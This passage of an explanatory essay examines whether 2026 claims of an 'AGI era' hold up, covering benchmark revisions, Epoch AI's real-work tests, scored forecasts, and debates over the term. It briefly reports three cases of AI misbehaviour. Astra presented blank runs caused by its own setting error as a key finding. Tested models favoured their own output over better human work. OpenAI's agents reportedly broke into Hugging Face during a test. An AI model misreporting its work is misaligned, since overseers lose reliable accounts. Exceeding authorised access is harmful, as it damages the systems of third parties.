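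Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found that five metrics had changed since the launch, according to TNW. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back within the post's first versions. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. Two of the changes helped Anthropic. The evidence points to a hurried launch with a tilt in OpenAI's favour, but doesn't show that anyone invented results.

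### Did Astra justify "the AGI era"?

On 10 September 2026 the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. The list begins with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. It also includes the coffee test of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. More recently, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

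The society concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It found evidence from Astra on several proposed dimensions of intelligence, but nobody had tested the model directly on others. It had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game. Astra might pass the missing tests, but Brockman and Huang announced a conclusion before anyone had done much of the work needed to support it.

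The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. A company can't count one model that excels at mathematics and another that excels at office work as a single AGI, except perhaps under the plural wording of OpenAI's charter.

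Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, was one of two Australian academics who gave Information Age different reasons for doubting Brockman. He said he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This prediction is useful because it could be proved wrong, but Walsh didn't report any such failures. He also thinks ARC-AGI-3 tests one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI.

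Rebecca Johnson, the Sydney evaluation researcher, thinks the hype moved "far too quickly" from scores on particular tests to talk of an era. A high score shows strong performance on that test, but in her view it can't show that a system belongs to a fundamentally different category of intelligence. She called AGI "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Taken strictly, though, her argument would mean that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI, including someone certain that it isn't.

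People can still judge the claim by a particular definition, including the speaker's own. 吴 notes that "GPT-6 Astra is AGI" is a technical claim, which commits the speaker to a standard, whereas "we have entered the AGI era" is a judgment about the period and leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Huang made the technical claim when he announced AGI's arrival with Astra. He had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman six months earlier, in March 2026, that he thought AGI had been achieved.

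### Real work, and new theorems, in late 2026

The charter defines AGI by paid work, and Epoch AI has the most direct evidence on whether current models can do it. Epoch gave leading models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, Astra and Fable 5.1 met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a human had handed it in, and the models may have met the easier standards, so the result doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the work.

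One of Astra's failures was a mistake that a careful research assistant would have caught. In a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the blanks as a key finding about what the tested models could do. When asked for a graphic, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

Epoch had also removed a simpler chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. The group now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once AI masters it, scores on the remaining tasks will understate how much of the job AI can do.

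Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models met the contractor standard when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and prefer their own output to better human work.

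Epoch is one small research group, and its staff may be harder to replace than most. But all the tasks were intellectual work done at a computer, and Brockman had said in April that the coming AGI would be able to do almost all such work.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The designers chose fields where they expect the best AI to be most valuable and left out industries such as government and real estate, so a perfect score would be very impressive but would not show that AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

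In mathematics, AI has gone well past what most people thought possible. Astra launched with two new results about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and had recently lowered that bound to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. It also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, which had stood for more than 80 years. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes solution followed within days.

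In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A few days later Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question.

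The Riemann proof came out in the same week as Epoch's finding that no model could do its staff's work to the required standard. Both results fit Morris and colleagues' scheme, in which a system can be superhuman at some tasks while its general level stays much lower. People who see proving deep theorems as the height of intelligence may well feel that AGI has come, while those who have to fix a model's mistakes at work probably won't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". These descriptions fit the evidence better than "the AGI era" did.

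The charge largely holds for statements that AGI has arrived. Under the definition in OpenAI's own charter, the September announcement went beyond the evidence, and newer models do not yet justify it. It is less clear whether any of them qualifies as "Competent AGI", because nobody has compared them with ordinary skilled adults across most intellectual tasks. The announcement would be true under a looser definition that requires only breadth, but the same claim would have been true of much earlier models, so it would tell people nothing new about Astra.

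### How the forecasts turned out

The charge of hype is much weaker for statements about timing, or at least for forecasts that can be scored. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened by that October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main exception, but they were only slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

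Todd, a writer, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that the sceptics were wrong. But most of his comparisons use public numbers, and several show that his own forecasts were wrong. He forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, and it reached 94% by September. He forecast 23% by the same date on a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro, and AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

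Researchers' forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In December 2024, a survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, within two years of the survey, and OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes solution would be a second. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He credits Eric Schmidt as one of the few people to predict anything like this, in July 2025. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

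The record looks worse for executives who predicted something broader than a test score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that collects prominent predictions, had settled five of its 11 by early September and marked only one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses include three by heads of AI companies:

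- Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The fourth came from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thought radiologists would soon be obsolete.

Five forecasts are too few to give a meaningful success rate, and the site picks the most publicized ones, which are probably bolder than average. It also judges the outcomes itself, and whether agents "joined the workforce" in 2025 depends on how many companies had to be using them, and for what. A forecast that came true eight months late counts as a miss, just like one that was hopeless from the start. Musk's forecast is the clearest failure because it set a date and a very high standard, and nearly a year after that date Epoch's staff could still do their own jobs better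 than the best models.

Most of the predictions Todd counts as correct concern measurable things such as test scores and revenue, while the failed predictions in the Ledger are mostly about what AI would do in the world. Todd agrees that, as he and most forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. The executives seem to have been good at predicting how fast the models would improve, but worse at predicting how quickly that would change ordinary work.

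Like Minsky's prediction of 1970, an earlier one by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon failed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes him as writing in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". Simon was a professor with no AI product to sell, so commercial motives can't be the only reason people get these dates wrong. But past failures don't show that today's predictions will fail too. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which happened after 39 years.

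The labs' other AGI forecasts are still open. The first due is Altman's, that OpenAI would have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026. OpenAI decides what to call its own systems, so it could fulfil this forecast at any time by calling one of them AGI. Brockman said "next couple of years" in April 2026, which would mean some time between 2028 and 2032 if Todd's rule of thumb also applied to longer forecasts, though he doesn't claim it does. Google DeepMind's paper of April 2025 gave 2030 as a plausible date for AGI by its own, fairly demanding standard.

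## Arguments over whether the word itself misleads

When the dates in these forecasts arrive, people will still need a definition of AGI to judge who was right. Some critics think this is reason enough to drop the term. Others would object to it even if everyone agreed on a definition, because they think it makes a few companies' plans look like everybody's future. A smaller group thinks AGI already exists, and that the term misleads because the labs use it to promise something still to come.

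### Can a vague term be wrong?

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of AI. The two worry mainly about accountability, because executives collect billions in private investment, and a growing amount of public money, for something so loosely described that nobody could show they had failed to deliver it. They point out that Zuckerberg has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI.

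Gopnik's objection is more basic, since she doubts that the term describes anything. She told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, but for the same reason they are bad at long-term planning. She expects machines to face similar trade-offs.

Even "human-level" is hard to define. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no standard list of tasks, no agreed way of combining the scores and no fixed limit on time or tools. Suppose a machine scores 90 for law and 30 for planning, while a person scores 60 for both. They are equal on average, but the machine is far behind if the lowest score counts, and the term "human-level" doesn't specify which method to use.

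Defenders of the term can reply that many useful ideas are disputed, and that people have argued for centuries about what counts as fairness without giving up on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares AGI with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called contested concepts, terms of praise that rival groups keep redefining to suit themselves. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) treats varied definitions as a natural result of asking what it would mean for a machine to rival human intelligence, and warns that sceptics may think their target is more uniform than it is. Researchers have also proposed ways to measure AGI, including the ten-faculty scheme of Burnell and colleagues.

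AGI is a vague term, but it has clear cases. Deep Blue was not AGI by anybody's definition, and a machine that could do every job would be AGI by nearly all of them. The best models of 2026 fall between these cases, where the vagueness is a problem and speakers can be held to account only if they say what they mean by the term. Google DeepMind defined it in its forecast for 2030, but Brockman did not at the Astra launch.

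A definition is less of a safeguard when the company making the claim also wrote the definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many definitions come from the labs and tend to resemble the best features of each lab's own model. Its example is Daniela Amodei, who has speculated that some current models have reached a kind of AGI and compares Claude's coding with that of Anthropic's top engineers.

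### "The argument to end all other arguments"

The AI Now Institute, which published Merchant's study of OpenAI's use of the term, thinks the main problem is what people use AGI to justify. If a machine could solve any problem, building it would take priority over every other solution. Schmidt, for example, has argued that people are not organised to deal with climate change, so it is better to build the data centres and let AI find the answer. AI Now notes that people who promised technical fixes in the past at least had to explain how they would work.

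AI Now argues that talk of AGI also makes the technology seem inevitable, by suggesting that if one company doesn't build it, another will, and that this gives governments an excuse to do little about the AI already in use. Nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, or parents who object to facial recognition in schools, then become bystanders to a great transformation. Hanna and Bender connect the promise of AGI to Stargate, the huge data-centre project announced at the White House in January 2025, and to a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed that year. The Senate later removed the ban.

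AI Now cites the Strategic Computing Initiative as a warning. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it in the 1980s, trying to build broadly capable AI. Like today's AI development, the programme relied on ever more data and computing power, and it failed by its own standards. This comparison was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. AI Now also dismissed the FrontierMath benchmark as a poor stand-in for scientific discovery, but by late 2026 the models that did well on it were helping to prove new theorems. They have not solved climate change, and AI Now is still right that nobody has explained how they would.

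Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres have tried to explain where the goal of building AGI came from. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously). DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their claim that the values behind AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. According to Gebru and Torres, the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, whose members talk about safety and benefiting humanity to avoid being held responsible for harm.

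Some of the history behind the TESCREAL label is easy to confirm. Klein, who helped Goertzel start the AGI conferences, was mainly interested in human immortality, and Hassabis sought DeepMind's first funding at the Singularity Summit. But Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the acronym treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will kill everyone, wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it leads to deaths. Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders see the assumptions such opponents share, but thinks the real dispute between Torres and the longtermists is factual. Someone who thinks AI might wipe out humanity within 30 years will worry about it more than someone who doesn't, whatever either of them believes about ethics, and the history of their ideas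 can't show which of them is right.

Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on history. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they write that engineers can test a system built for a specific use, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Testers can still check a particular model for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking, but not for every use people might make of a general system. The more general a product is, the less a company can promise on the basis of its safety tests.

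The usual reply to critics who dismiss AGI is that the labs might succeed. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that AGI would be "the biggest thing that would ever happen", so people should take it seriously even if it comes much later than the executives predict. Malo Bourgon, who runs a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, made a similar case to Canadian members of parliament, telling them that the companies were trying to make all intellectual labour economically redundant and that "you can call it AGI or something else" (openparliament.ca).

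Some people who share the critics' politics worry about the consequences of dismissing AI. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage with AI and so has ceded the debate to the right. Bracy, a progressive, agrees in *The Critics are Right* that the left risks losing the political battle over AI. She says the left is accused of treating the technology as "fancy autocomplete" when most of the public now considers it revolutionary.

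One can take the labs' aims seriously without believing in AGI. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. He considers OpenAI negligent and suspects that its staff excused the risk because they thought they were serving a far grander goal. He allows that the company's plans to sell shares may also have played a part. On his account, belief in AGI is already doing harm, and would be even if it were false.

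AI Now objects only to the claim that the labs will build AGI whatever anyone does, not to the claim that they may build it. Its objection applies to officials who treat the race as inevitable. It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, or to the many Americans in the AIMS survey who supported a ban, since nobody has a reason to ban something they consider unavoidable. AI Now uses examples, not measurements, to address the separate question of whether attention to AGI takes attention away from present harms. Journalists could reduce that risk with little effort by following the advice of the critic Max Read, who told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters should be precise about what they mean when they publish predictions about AI.

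### A poor target for research?

Sixteen researchers from universities, companies and non-profits have asked their own field to give up AGI as a goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. The researchers argue that the shared term makes them and their colleagues seem to agree on what they want when they don't. It also makes choices about values look technical, and people can call a tool general to put off deciding what it is for. Money or luck can lead a field to adopt a goal with little merit, and the researchers give OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work as an example. They add that experts in other subjects and the people the technology will affect have little say.

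The sixth trap is bad science. If researchers announce that a model has "imagination" because it can link an object to its visual surroundings, it is unclear what result would have shown that the model lacked it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think a goal as vague as AGI encourages this kind of claim. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to spread computing power more evenly among them.

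They also consider the view that AGI would be a good goal if researchers defined it better, and concede that careful definitions like Google DeepMind's might avoid some of the traps. They reject the view mainly because the words "intelligence" and "general" suggest so much that people will keep associating them with utopias and disasters, however cautious the researchers are.

The goal of AGI has sometimes led to the specific work its critics ask for. Research by Kirkpatrick and colleagues on forgetting, for example, started from what AGI would need and produced a measured improvement on one weakness of neural networks. In the early 2000s, AGI researchers were themselves a neglected minority that a more varied field would have protected. The case for variety is much stronger now that the companies chasing AGI control most of the computing power, but the problem is how the field divides its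 resources, which renaming the goal wouldn't change.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a different single goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), they argue that even human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is probably the best human chess player ever, yet computers beat him easily. The group thinks human intelligence seems general only because people can't see the many things they are hopeless at. Its members include Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who has founded a company to build the kind of AI the paper recommends.

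Hassabis and Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people never have enough of any of these.

The group argues that true generality is unattainable, citing a mathematical result known as "no free lunch", which states that no method of learning or searching is best when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a program has seen ten digits of a sequence of zeros and ones and must guess the eleventh. Across all possible sequences, half continue with a zero and half with a one, so every way of guessing is right half the time. But the sequences that people care about have patterns, and a program that is good at finding patterns can do well on many of them. The theorem therefore rules out a machine that is best at every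 imaginable task, but it has little bearing on whether a machine could match the range of human abilities.

The paper's case for specialized AI has also weakened, since Claude, a general-purpose model, settled the Riemann hypothesis. Goldfeder and colleagues' own goal is AI that can learn to exceed people "at anything important that we can do", which leaves open what counts as important.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) takes a milder position. It calls the direct pursuit of AGI premature because the abilities AGI would have to build on are not ready, and describes its argument as "anti-shortcut" rather than anti-AGI.

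### A milestone nobody can see

In May 2025 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that the lack of a definition is a symptom of a deeper problem. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, which had visibly worked and changed the world at once. They predicted that the arrival of AGI would be neither obvious nor immediately transformative, and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

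They sort definitions into three kinds and find a fault in each:

- **Effects on the world.** OpenAI's charter belongs here. Kapoor and Narayanan like its focus on impact, but point out that whether AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. No laboratory test of the system alone can settle that.
- **Inner workings.** Some researchers ask whether a system really understands, but nobody knows how to observe this.
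- **Test scores.** Companies can train for a test without making a system that is useful outside it.

They also distinguish an AI's capability from the power people give it. A model may be able to run a company's finances, but someone still has to give it access to the accounts. They expect the economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did, because firms have to reorganise their work around any new technology.

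This argument has held up well in one respect, since Brockman's announcement produced little besides headlines and the large economic effects have yet to appear. But the AGI clause was still in force when the essay came out, and even an arbitrary milestone matters a great deal once it is written into an agreement. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they could be wrong about AI that rapidly improves itself. They recommend watching for it directly, since a system could count as AGI without being close to that point.

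### Do warnings sell the product?

Bender has written that "AI doomerism is also #AIhype", because a warning that software could take over the world makes the product sound powerful even while condemning it. AI Now adds that such warnings feed the idea of an arms race that the United States has to win against China. It also suggests that the people most vocal about the danger have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, and cites Geoffrey Hinton.

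This criticism is unfair to many of them if it is meant as a charge about their motives. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, Adler no longer works for OpenAI, and Yudkowsky does not sell AI models.

Bender and AI Now can answer that a warning may help the industry whatever its author intended. The evidence for that is thin. The alarming pages in Hou and colleagues' experiment made readers more negative about AI, an effect advertisers wouldn't want. But the researchers didn't test investors or defence officials, who may hear "dangerous" as "powerful" and decide to buy. A commenter on *AGI Hype*, an essay about why the industry benefits when policymakers focus on extinction, describes the predicament of someone who believes that AGI is near and could kill everyone, and that companies should therefore stop building it. The commenter complains that policymakers and funders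 act as though that conclusion were meaningless.

The suspicion is more reasonable when the person giving the warning runs a lab. One sensible check is to look at what that person asks for. A chief executive who describes the danger and then asks for limits on his own company stands to lose something if people listen, while one who asks for more computing power doesn't. Neither request determines whether the warning is true.

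### Already here, or impossible

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the labs were promising something they had already built. They compared that year's chatbots with ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from 1945 that is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Unlike a narrow system, which does what its engineers planned, a language model will attempt almost anything a user can describe, including tasks nobody trained it for. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader range of abilities. He accepts that people are different, since brain damage can take away someone's speech but leave them able to do mathematics or play chess.

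Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give four reasons why other people are reluctant to agree with them: doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economic consequences. They share some of the doubts about the tests. The other three reasons are guesses about motives, which don't refute an opponent's argument, just as the history of eugenics doesn't refute Hassabis.

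In Nature in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics, concluded that current AI has general intelligence "by reasonable standards". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports their starting definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They argue that we judge other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines the same way. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. They think the best models have reached the first two, ordinary conversation and expert performance, such as an olympiad gold medal. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. That looked well out of reach in February, but no longer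 does since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Philosophers who commented on Daily Nous were not all persuaded. Daniel Story pointed out that the four define AGI by what humans can do, then call it human-centred bias to object that some of those things require a body. Will Conner thought general intelligence might require forming one's own goals. The four answer that the Oracle of Delphi could be intelligent while speaking only when asked a question, but Conner found this answer too brief.

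Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour can't be enough to show intelligence. Imagine a table that lists a good reply to every possible message. It would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. The table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin's logical point that good answers do not guarantee intelligence is still sound. Whether it matters for AGI depends on the definition. How a machine produces its answers is crucial if AGI means a mind like ours, but under the charter's definition, a table that did an accountant's work would still replace the accountant.

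*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosopher's blog, objects more to the four researchers' question than to their reasoning, and criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence." Kenny Easwaran, another commenter on Daily Nous, noted that the researchers had set aside Gopnik's view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in people, as too far from most discussion of AI.

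At the other extreme, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because it would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. Opponents reply that brains are physical and that computers can simulate physical things. They also cite theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like. Those theorems prove that a suitable network exists, but not that anyone could find it by training. The impossibility thesis also has a gap, because it assumes that a machine must model a human mind to match the mind's abilities. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis although nobody had a mathematical model of a mathematician.

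### The case for saying it openly

The companies have a good defence for using the term, whether or not AGI is near. If a company is trying to build machines that outperform people at most paid work, the public ought to know, and OpenAI told them in its 2018 charter. DeepMind's 2014 website didn't mention AGI. The friendlier names of 2025 are not much better, because they don't convey what the technology might do to people's jobs.

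People outside the labs have made good use of the plainer language. Bourgon could tell legislators what the companies were aiming at because the companies had announced it, and Musk's lawyers built a case on OpenAI's stated mission. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, called the executives' retreat from AGI "a betrayal". It objected on behalf of the scientists who had pursued the idea through seven decades of failure and ridicule, but the public lost something too, because a vaguer aim is harder to oppose.

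Openness of this kind requires a company to give everyone the same account. OpenAI did not, because it worded its mission differently in its 2018 testimony to Congress than in its charter. The defence also does not cover Altman's and Brockman's contradictory remarks about AGI's arrival.

A company can also be candid without using the term. A voter would learn more from "We are trying to build software that does most office jobs better than the people who now do them" than from "AGI" or any of its substitutes. OpenAI's charter has included a sentence much like that since 2018, and at the Astra launch Brockman could have read it out and said whether the model met that description.
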